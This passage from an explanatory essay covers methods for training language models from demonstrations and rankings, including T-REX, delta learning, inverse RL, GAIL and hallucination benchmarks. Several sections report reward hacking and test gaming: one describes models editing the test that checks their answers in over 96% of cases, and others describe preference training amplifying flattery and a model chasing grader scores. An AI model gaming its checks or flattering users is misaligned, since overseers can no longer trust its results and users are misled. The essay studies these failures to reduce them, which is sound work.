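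The penalty for moving away from the starting model also affects how often the model says "I don't know". Suppose the perfect copy, which says it 10% of the time, trains on the +1, −1 and 0 rule. By the formula for the best policy, it will say "I don't know" 14% of the time if the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 1, 65% if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 94% if $\beta$ is 0.05. Gao objects that the usual penalty penalizes correcting a model's confidence as much as any other change. He would like one that penalizes such corrections lightly and other changes heavily.

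### Outplaying every demonstration

Rankings can also make poor demonstrations useful. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) presented a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. It gives a program recordings of a task ranked from worst to best. Earlier methods inferred a demonstrator's goal by looking for a reward under which the demonstrator seemed nearly perfect, so clumsy demonstrations led to clumsy behavior. T-REX looks for a reward that explains the ranking, and that reward may keep rising for behavior better than any in the recordings.

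A neural network assigns a reward to each moment of play, and the total over a recording is its score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Brown and colleagues trained the network on thousands of pairs of short clips cut from the recordings, which let them use only 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games. The demonstrations came from a game-playing program at different points in its training. The researchers ranked them by their true game scores but hid the scores from the network. A second program then learned to play by maximizing the inferred reward.

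| Game | Best demonstration | Behavior cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while behavior cloning did worse than the average demonstration in all of them. In Q*bert, T-REX found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. With recordings of human beginners, it beat the best player in three of five games. In simulated robot walking, Brown and colleagues replaced the rankings with the order in which a learning program had produced the recordings, assuming that later attempts were better. On most of the tests, this worked about as well as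 true rankings.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, published by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic in 2021, made the same comparison for language. It compared models trained to imitate good answers with models trained to rank answers by quality. The ranking models were much better at picking out the better answer, and they often improved more with size. But where answers were simply right or wrong, training a model to tell them apart worked about as well as imitation. These tests measured how well models recognized good answers, which is easier than writing them.

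OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used SFT first and then reinforcement learning, an order that many later assistants followed. Annotators wrote demonstrations for SFT and then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used its scores for reinforcement learning. People generally preferred the resulting answers, but the hallucination results that readers of Goldberg's post argued over did not clearly favor reinforcement learning.

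### Learning from two weak answers

T-REX required information about which of two poor performances was better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same kind of information can improve a language model that is already better than both of the answers being compared. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between two answers the delta.

One experiment used a dataset of ranked answers, excluding any written by a model about as good as Llama 3 or better. SFT on the preferred answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, because the model was copying weaker ones. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

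In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues counted the bold headings in each answer. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81.1 when the preferred answer in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two, and the model ended up making nearly every word a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed.

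Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on the complete training procedure of Tülu 3, an open assistant whose developers had strong models write answers and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to grade them. They started from its SFT version and used answers from two small Qwen models, always marking the answer from the three-billion-parameter model as better than the one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o would have made the same choice 80.5% of the time. The average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 that the original data produced. On one mathematics test the score rose from 31.2 to 42.6, but on PopQA, which tests recall of facts, it rose only from 29.6 to 31.7. One would expect this if comparisons help a model use what it has learned but teach it few new facts.

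To explain the effect, Geng and colleagues prove a result for a much simpler learner, which sorts points into two classes. It trains on labels from a better teacher, $y_c$, and a worse one, $y_r$, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\bigl(\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\bigr)$$

When both teachers give the same label, the two terms cancel and the learner's estimate doesn't change. So a mistake that both teachers make doesn't affect the learner, whereas a vote among experts would adopt it. Where the teachers differ, the better one is right more often, so on average the learner moves toward the truth even if it is already more accurate than either of them. The learner also picks up some of the teachers' errors. With enough dimensions, these rarely reinforce the learner's own errors, but they accumulate if training goes on too long.

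The delta has to be large enough, but even a large delta doesn't guarantee improvement. Gains grew with the delta until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Training Tülu to prefer answers from the largest Qwen model to those from the next two sizes down made it worse. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell, which DPO allows because its loss depends only on the difference between them. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good answers along with slightly worse ones.

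The Allen Institute for AI, where some of Geng's coauthors work, used delta learning to build the DPO data for OLMo 3. After DPO, OLMo 3 declined many more biography requests without giving fewer correct facts, though that comparison can't separate the effect of the delta from everything else in the data.

### What the judges don't know

A judge who doesn't know the answer may reward a confident error. Suppose judges catch 70% of the wrong answers in the four-answer example and mark the rest as right. Under the +1, −1 and 0 rule, the best guess then scores an average of 0.4 + 0.18 − 0.42 = +0.16, so guessing beats "I don't know". Judges would have to catch more than five sixths of the wrong answers for "I don't know" to score higher. Annotators no longer put knowledge the model lacks into its training answers, but gaps in their own knowledge can now mislead it.

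A larger penalty can make up for missed errors. If each detected error loses 3 points, the same guess scores −0.68. But a model that was 60% sure of its answer would then say "I don't know" too. Developers would also need to know roughly how often their judges are fooled.

Random errors in judging tend to cancel over many comparisons. Brown and colleagues had crowd workers rank the Atari recordings and took the most common of six votes. The results agreed with the true scores for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. A steady preference for confident wording doesn't cancel, because it pushes every comparison in the same direction.

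Goldberg proposes giving the judge the knowledge it lacks by supplying a human-written answer to each question. The model writes its own answer, and the judge, a second model trained to compare texts, checks whether the two mean the same thing. The model can therefore score well in its own words. Goldberg thinks this is practical because comparing two texts requires no outside facts, so SFT can teach it without teaching a model to guess. The method still needs people who know the answers, and it works best for questions with one right answer.

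### What the judges like

People may also favor answers that flatter or agree with them, and training on preferences can magnify this bias. Suppose that between two equally good answers, judges choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that flattered half the time would come to do so 98% of the time. Behavior cloning on text by people who flatter 60% of the time would produce a model that also flatters 60% of the time.

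The same arithmetic magnifies a preference for honesty, so the result depends heavily on who judges and what they look for. Developers can have someone other than the person who asked judge the answers, hide the asker's opinions from the judges, and have them rate accuracy separately from tone. These measures should reduce the incentive to flatter a particular user, but they won't remove a preference that most judges share.

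A reward model also doesn't capture the judges' preferences exactly, so training can favor answers that it overrates. Gao warns that such failures can be more varied and harder to predict than those of copying. In Pong, for example, the reward that T-REX inferred was highest for long, close games. In Hero, the player trained with T-REX scored 0, while even behavior cloning scored 2,167. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can also push a preference much further than anyone would want, as with the model that turned almost every word into a heading.

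Training less or raising $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point, where the scores are more reliable, but also preserves more of what SFT taught it, including any habit of guessing. Gao therefore expects that a model trained first by copying and then by reward may have the problems of both methods, one, or neither, depending on how far the second stage moves the model.

Some users report that the difficulty persists in current models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, and it can't show which part of the training is responsible.

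### Tests that reward guessing

Even with good judges, developers choose among models partly by their scores on public tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that most of these tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. This is the rule in the last row of the scoring table, where guessing always gives the higher expected score. On the four-answer question, a model that always guesses gets 40%, while one that answers "I don't know" gets zero. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* lists four popular tests with this fault, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench.

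*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that adding a new test for hallucination would not help much as long as developers compete on the old ones. It recommends changing how the existing tests are scored. In a talk on the paper, Santosh Vempala, a Georgia Tech computer scientist who worked on it, proposed 1 point for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

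*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that already works this way. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it to compare models on 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1, and a partly right answer or no answer 0. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions.

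That last figure is what the firm calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an updated version from October 2026, defines it as:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, so its results aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) give these rates for leading models in October and November:

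| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

A model with a rate of 50% can get far fewer than half of its answers wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's rate and overall score of 48 imply that it answered about 65 of every 100 questions correctly and 17 wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 correctly and about 5 wrongly, so it scored higher, at 54.

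Artificial Analysis has also built this incentive into its main ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives a weight of 10% to the share of right answers on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, one more guess would raise the ranking score only if it were at least 58% likely to be right.

The low rates show that a leading model can decline to answer nearly all the questions it would get wrong, but not that ranking, or any other method, is the reason. Each company uses its own pretraining text, demonstrations, judges and scoring rules, and changes several of them between releases. From Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon, the share of right answers rose by ten percentage points while the hallucination rate nearly tripled. The rates also cover different sets of questions, because each model fails on different ones.

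Jackson and colleagues explain that all models taking the test are told to answer only if they are confident, and that no answer is better than a wrong one. A low rate may therefore come from following that instruction as much as from a habit of honesty, and the same model might guess more when a user asks a question without such an instruction. To find out what SFT contributes, researchers have to fine-tune copies of one base model on different answers and keep everything else the same.

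## The case for inferring the goal behind a demonstration

Ranking needs people to judge a model's answers, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward from the demonstrations alone. It assumes that a demonstration is good evidence of what a person wants but a poor guide to how a different agent should get it. For example, a robot that watches a person stack blocks should learn that the goal is a standing pile. To pursue that goal, the robot should stack slowly, even though nobody demonstrated slow stacking.

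*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) adds two practical reasons. Many organizations already have demonstrations, such as doctors' prescriptions or transcripts of good customer service, and they may not be allowed to send private records to outside annotators for ranking.

### From behavior to a reward

Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behavior. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that people usually choose well and that worse choices are exponentially rarer. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the demonstrator gives that answer with probability:

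$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two answers to all possible answers. An answer worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

The program then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. If $\pi_r$ is the behavior that the current reward would produce, each training step changes the reward in this direction:

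$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\bigl[\nabla r(x,y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}\bigl[\nabla r(x,y)\bigr]$$

The step raises the reward for what people did and lowers it for what a learner pursuing the current reward would do.

Suppose the reward depends only on whether the pile is standing, and the human could either stack fast or knock the pile over. The human succeeds 95% of the time, so a standing pile must be worth about 2.9 points more than a collapsed one (log(0.95/0.05)). A robot that can only stack slowly or fail should then always stack slowly.

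The result depends on what the reward can measure and on what the human could have done. If the human could also have stacked slowly but never did, and the reward includes a term for speed, the best fit penalizes slowness so heavily that the robot would go back to knocking over the pile. To prevent this, someone still has to decide that speed doesn't matter.

### A judge that learns to recognize human work

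Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, uses a neural network as a judge. The judge reads an answer and estimates the probability $D(x,y)$ that it came from the demonstrator. It trains on human answers and on the learner's current answers to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\bigl[\log D(x,y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{model}}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - D(x,y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

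The learner trains by reinforcement learning to raise the judge's estimate, then the judge trains on the learner's new answers, and the two steps repeat. Christiano describes the same game between Eva and Arthur.

If people give an answer 30% of the time and the model gives it 10% of the time, the best possible judge puts the probability that a human wrote it at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. The log odds are log(0.75/0.25) = log(0.30/0.10) ≈ 1.10. Sun and van der Schaar use these log odds as the reward and show that maximizing the average reward minimizes KL(model, human). SFT minimizes the same divergence in the other order, KL(human, model). *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that the original form of GAIL minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions alike.

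Once the model matches the people exactly, the judge gives every answer a probability of one half, so the reward is the same for every answer. The judge therefore learns how the model currently differs from people, and another learner may not be able to use that as a goal. In Arbital's essay on apprenticeship learning, Christiano makes a similar point about an early IRL method by Abbeel and Ng, whose learner can never outperform the expert and reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that the method can measure.

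### Covering everything or settling on one thing

The order of the divergence matters when the model can't match people exactly. Suppose programmers solve a problem with a loop 49% of the time and with recursion 49% of the time, and in the other 2% they muddle the two and the program fails. A small model can either attempt both methods and often muddle them, or use only loops.

| | Loop | Recursion | Muddle | KL(human, model) | KL(model, human) |
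|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 49% | 2% | | |
| Model that attempts both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Model that settles on loops | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

SFT favors the model that attempts both methods, because KL(human, model) heavily penalizes neglecting anything people often do. That model's programs fail 40% of the time. Because KL(model, human) penalizes doing what people rarely do, the adversarial reward favors the model that sticks to loops. Its programs are less varied, but they work.

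Settling helps only if the learner can do well at something people also do. A judge that measures speed would still make the block-stacking robot fail, because the human never stacks slowly.

The order also matters when annotators know more than the model, but only if the judge knows what they knew. In the earlier example, annotators answered 90% of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to the rest, while the model's best guess was right 40% of the time. The annotators never gave a wrong answer, so if the judge knows the right answers, KL(model, human) is infinite for a model that ever guesses wrongly. It is log 10, or about 2.3, for a model that always says "I don't know", so that model scores better. A judge that doesn't know the right answers can tell only that people sound sure 90% of the time, so it rewards the model for sounding sure as often as they do, just as SFT does.

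### Is this any different from fine-tuning?

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, apply maximum-likelihood IRL to language models as a problem with two levels. At the lower level, a model pursues a reward while staying close to its starting point, which leads to the best policy given earlier for reward training. At the upper level, the reward changes so that this policy, $\pi_r$, makes the human answers as probable as possible:

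$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{human}}\bigl[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference from SFT with a prompt that has three equally likely answers and a single demonstration, which gives the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to the third answer. Their method limits the reward to between 0 and $R$, so the reward that best fits the demonstration is $R$ for the third answer and 0 for the others. It also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, with weight $\beta$. If $R$ is twice $\beta$, the third answer ends up with a probability of 79% and the others keep 11% each, which preserves some of what the model had learned before.

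But this result depends on the limit on the reward. Without it, the reward for the third answer could grow forever and the model would end up exactly where SFT takes it, because the upper level is the SFT objective and an unrestricted reward can produce any policy. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) reaches a related conclusion. It shows that, under standard assumptions, token-by-token SFT is equivalent to a form of IRL, and it extracts a reward for every token from a model after SFT. If SFT is already a kind of goal inference, any advantage of IRL has to come from what researchers add to it, such as limits on the reward, a choice of what it can measure, or training on the model's own answers.

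*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the addition explicit. It rewrites an IRL method called IQLearn as the SFT loss plus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \text{human}}\Bigl[\lambda\bigl(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\bigr)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)\Bigr]$$

Here $v(s)$ is an estimate of the value of a partial answer $s$, $s'$ is the same answer with token $a$ added, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future value. The penalty is large when a token's probability doesn't fit the change in value it brings, so training on a token takes account of what comes after it. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary SFT. The method takes little compute because it needs no samples from the model. In tests on T5 models of up to three billion parameters, it brought small gains in grade-school mathematics and summarizing, and the outputs were more varied.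 With GAIL, by contrast, the researchers had to start from a model already trained by SFT and keep part of the SFT loss.

### Human answers as winners

Li and colleagues also derive a method that raises the probability of the human answer and lowers the probability of an answer the model has just written, without building a separate reward model. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a special case in which the model writes its answers less often. SPIN uses the DPO loss and always treats the human answer as the preferred one. DITTO, which Shaikh and colleagues introduced the same year, applies the idea to a handful of demonstrations from one person. It also ranks the outputs of later versions of the model above those of earlier ones.

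These methods seem to teach a model something about quality that SFT misses. Li and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on only the preferred answers from ranked pairs in Anthropic's data. After SFT, the model gave the rejected answers in the test pairs higher probability than the preferred ones. After either of their reward-learning methods, it gave the preferred answers higher probability, although it had never seen a rejected answer. General ability improved modestly. One of their methods raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average on six tests from 59.48 to 61.03, and two rounds of SPIN raised it to 61.02.

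SPIN trains a model to prefer the human answer over its own, but this doesn't fix a knowledge gap. If the human answer contains a fact the model hasn't learned, SPIN raises the probability of that fact, just as SFT does. If the model's own attempt was an honest "I don't know", SPIN also makes that reply less likely.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, returned to using a separate reward model. In each round, they trained it to score demonstrations above the language model's current answers, then trained the language model on the new scores. They compared this method with SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, using conversations from UltraChat. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, and RewardBench measures how often a reward scores the better of two answers higher.

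| | Average of six tests | Grade-school mathematics | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 60.0% | 39.9% | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, two rounds | 59.8% | 24.8% | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| Separate reward, two rounds | 62.8% | 41.2% | 6.60 | 69.8% |

SPIN raised the model's MT-Bench score to 6.16 in its first round, but made the model much worse in later rounds. The separate reward kept improving the model, but the reward's accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, so it had learned little from the demonstrations about which answers are safe.

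In another experiment, a one-billion-parameter model learned to summarize from 10,000 summaries by a model nearly seven times its size. With SFT, GPT-4o preferred the smaller model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time, and the reward training raised this to 33%. The demonstrator was again a machine, so neither the writer's body nor a human writing style could interfere with the learning.

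### Who wrote it, or how good is it?

A judge can recognize human answers by features unrelated to quality. People may write shorter answers, make more typing errors or mention their kitchens. Training a model to pass as human would then reward it for falsely claiming that it has made a soup for years, which is one of the faults that inferring the goal should remove.

Sun and van der Schaar expected this problem and changed the judge's training data. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the judge to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, without showing it any demonstrations. Because both sets of answers come from nearly the same model, the judge can't rely much on differences in habit between the demonstrator and the model. It should mostly learn to detect the improvement that fine-tuning brought.

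The test used requests from Anthropic's data and demonstrations written by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each request, and the judge chose one. On requests for help, a GPT-4 grader preferred the chosen answer to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer 93% of the time and preferred the ordinary answer 3% of the time. On a set about avoiding harm, the figures were 68% and 18%. A reward model trained on human rankings did slightly better on the first set and worse on the second. Judges trained on the demonstrations themselves did worse than the one that wasn't.

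The solution has a drawback that these tests wouldn't reveal. The judge rewards whatever SFT changed, so if SFT taught the model to sound sure of facts it lacks, the judge will learn to reward that.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, had human demonstrations to work with. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to correct Python programs, using 22,000 corrections that people had written. Reinforcement learning on whether the program passed its tests made the model more accurate, but it rewrote whole programs even though its instructions told it not to. Training on the judge alone produced small, human-looking corrections and no gain in accuracy. The judge could see how people edit, but it couldn't see which edits work. Multiplying the two rewards gave the best result:

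$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} D(x,y) & \text{if the program passes its tests} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as those people make.

For short stories, the judge relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung back and forth as the model adapted to the judge. Here too, people had to decide what the judge should look at. Damani and colleagues had another model summarize each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the judge only the summaries, after which training became steadier. In pairwise comparisons with human stories, GPT-5.5 chose the model's story 22% of the time, up from 2% before training.

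The paper's best evidence that demonstrations can convey a goal comes from a puzzle in which the model has to reach a number by arithmetic but can also edit the test that checks its answer. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them cheated. Models trained with SFT and then rewarded for passing the test ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Adding the judge cut cheating to 1% of answers and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Cheating rose briefly early in training and then almost disappeared, presumably because the judge learned to recognize it once it became common.

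Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the judge further. Their judge rates each answer using eight numbers that describe its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another model, its topics and its length. The judge is a simple formula, so they could read off what it rewarded. When they fitted it once and kept it fixed, it rewarded length, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the judge usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the demonstrations. Refitting the judge during training kept answers near 648 tokens and greatly improved their quality. A Gemini model preferred them to the original assistant's answers in 86% of decided comparisons, against 58% with the fixed judge and 79% for SFT alone.

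Wiliński and colleagues could also solve the problem without refitting, by removing length from the eight numbers, which brought the fixed judge to 84%. On another model, Google's Gemma 3, rewarding the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly, without using the demonstrations at this stage, worked better than the inferred reward (76% against 62%). Much of what looks like inference of a goal may therefore come from the choice of features, which already reflect a view of what a good answer is. The demonstrations in this study came from GPT-5.1.

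### More capable judges

Some recent methods rely on language models as judges to look past superficial signs of authorship. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one model as both learner and judge. The learner reasons and answers a question. The judge sees that answer next to the expert's, reasons about both, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The judge earns 1 point for a correct choice and, in one setting, 0.55 for a tie, so in that setting it should pick an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. The learner earns a point for fooling the judge and part of a point for a tie.

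Without the tie, a judge facing a perfect learner could only guess, and its random verdicts would make training unstable. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 41.3% with the full method, compared with 38.6% without ties, 35.9% when the judge didn't reason, and 35.4% when the judge didn't keep practicing on old answers. SFT scored 35.7%.

A seven-billion-parameter model scored 57.5% on the same problems, compared with 42.3% for SFT and 66.2% for reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers. In poetry, where no program can check the result, GPT-5 chose the model's poem over the expert's 25% of the time, compared with 6% for SFT.

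In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a separate judge that can be much larger than the learner. They argue that superficial signs stop being useful once the learner has matched the length and format of the examples, because the judge can then succeed only by finding deeper differences. They tested this on three tasks with definite answers, so that they could hide the correct-answer check during training and use it afterward.

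| Task | SFT | Reinforcement learning with the check | Reinforcement learning with the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 94.9% |
| Writing arithmetic to reach a target | 44.9% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 94.5% | 67.9% | 81.6% |

So a judge can learn correctness from examples, although Damani and colleagues' judge did not. This judge had easier tasks, because a bare number or formula leaves little room for style. A larger judge also helped. On the second task, the learner reached 88% with a 32-billion-parameter judge but only 72% with a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The comparison with SFT is weaker evidence than it appears, because the examples contained no working. SFT therefore trained the model to write down a product immediately, while reinforcement learning let it work the product out first.

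If the examples include the expert's reasoning, a judge can learn to evaluate that too. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a reward learned this way trained models better than SFT in most of the settings tried, and located errors in reasoning with up to 86% accuracy.

Even a very good judge doesn't close the knowledge gap. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write summaries of medical research proposals from their titles, using real summaries of funded proposals as examples. Readers who had or were working toward doctorates in biomedicine saw a real summary and a generated one and had to pick the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training, so these readers could no longer tell the model's summaries from real ones. Five language models given the same task chose wrongly only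 about 35% of the time, so there were still differences that a model could detect. During training, the model also began to base its hypotheses on preliminary findings, which real applicants have but which it had to invent because it had only a title. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

Comparing answers side by side has a different weakness. Cai and colleagues give their judge the expert's answer, so it can detect a wrong guess even without knowledge of the subject. But if the experts answer every question, "I don't know" loses every comparison, while a guess sometimes ties. Training then rewards guessing, just as a test does when it gives no credit for abstaining.

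### What did the demonstrator know?

To infer a goal from behavior, a program has to make assumptions about what the person knew and how well they chose. If it assumes that the annotators who answered 90% of questions knew only what the model knows, it will conclude that they kept answering with a 40% chance of being right. That makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer, $W$, is less than two thirds of the reward for a right one, $R$, so that $0.4R > 0.6W$. The program will therefore infer a penalty that small, and a model that optimizes for the inferred reward will guess.

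Now suppose the program assumes, correctly, that the annotators knew the answers they gave. Those answers are then consistent with any penalty for errors, because the annotators made none. The only evidence about the penalty is in the 10% of replies that say "I don't know", where the annotators chose to decline rather than guess. The program can infer a minimum penalty from that choice if it also has the probability that a guess would have been right. SFT uses these replies to teach the model how often to decline. IRL could use them to learn why the annotators declined, but only with correct assumptions about what they knew. IRL therefore still has to account for the mismatch that made copying fail.

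Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this problem in 2018. The same behavior fits a person who pursues a goal perfectly, one who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option, and one who has no goal and acts from fixed habits. More data can't separate these explanations, because all three predict the same behavior. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd ones can be about as simple as the sensible one. Christiano has argued that the problem would remain even if we knew what a person would do in every possible situation. To do better than the person, a system has to know which of their actions were mistakes, and it can't learn that from behavior alone.

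In practice nobody considers the absurd explanations for a demonstration, and a rough assumption such as maximum-entropy IRL's is enough to rule them out. That is sufficient for the block-stacking human, whose failures are clearly accidents. It works less well for annotators, because the plausible explanations that remain differ on what we need to infer. Someone who writes a confident answer may have known it, looked it up or bluffed.

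Additional information can settle some of these questions. Annotators could record whether they remembered a fact or looked it up, so the program doesn't have to infer it. Rankings help with mistakes, since T-REX could learn from clumsy play when the recordings were ranked from worse to better. Where a program can check correctness directly, as in Damani and colleagues' bug fixes, the demonstrations only need to show what else people want.

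## Does SFT teach guessing, or does it damage what the model knew?

SFT on facts that a model doesn't know makes it state more falsehoods. Several groups have measured this, but they disagree about the cause. Schulman and Goldberg argued that such training teaches a model to answer when it doesn't know. A newer explanation is that storing new facts damages old ones, so the model gets questions wrong that it used to get right. The first explanation calls for teaching the model to decline, and the second for training that protects the facts it already knows.

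### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

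| Group | How the base model answered | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but a sampled one was | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
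| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The sorting is an estimate, but it seems to work. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions with correct answers and varied the share that were Unknown. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

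The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs (passes through the training data), when it had learned most of the known answers and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, the Unknown examples did almost no harm, and removing them barely changed the result. If training continued for 50 epochs, until the model had memorized everything, accuracy fell, and it fell further when more of the examples were Unknown. A simple formula fits the accuracy, in percent, throughout training:

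$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. When half the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

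The harm grew as the model memorized, which suggests Goldberg was wrong to expect that memorizing a single unknown answer would do little harm. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

A model trained only on MaybeKnown examples scored 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained only on HighlyKnown examples, mainly because it did better on MaybeKnown test questions. A developer who trains a model only on facts it recalls perfectly may therefore leave it worse at recalling facts it knows less well.

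### What falling accuracy can show

The damage also spread to kinds of questions absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers its knowledge doesn't support.

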